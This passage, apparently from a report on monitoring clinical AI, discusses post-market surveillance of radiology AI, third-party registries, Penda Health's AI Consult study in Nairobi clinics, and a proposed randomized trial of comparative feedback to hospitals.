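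*How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* notes that both US and European rules require manufacturers to monitor devices after sale. A manufacturer can see patterns across customers that no single hospital can, but it has a commercial interest in blaming a poor result on the hospital's patients or data. A registry run by a third party gives the manufacturer and the hospital figures that neither controls.

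### AI Consult in Nairobi

Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, Kenya, gave clinicians an AI system and feedback on how they used it. The system, AI Consult, uses an OpenAI language model to check a clinician's notes and decisions during a visit. A green, yellow or red signal shows whether it has found a possible error, and the clinician decides what to do.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians with and without an AI decision support tool across 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Independent doctors who rated the care found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Penda and OpenAI staff carried out the study, so they had an interest in a good result.

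To get clinicians to use the tool, Penda also had colleagues coach them and managers track how they used it and encourage those who used it little. This resembles audit and feedback on how clinicians respond to AI. But the comparison group had neither the tool nor this support, so the study can't show how much of the benefit came from the feedback. To find out, Penda would need to give everyone the tool and randomly choose which clinicians receive feedback.

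The study also compared clinicians rather than AI instances. None of the feedback trials described in earlier sections tested whether hospitals correct their AI systems after seeing how other hospitals' instances perform. A registry such as Assess-AI could run such a trial by sending comparative reports to a random half of its new members at once and to the others six months later. Researchers would then audit the same number of scans at every site, using the same outcome label, and count the faults each hospital corrected and the cases its AI still missed.
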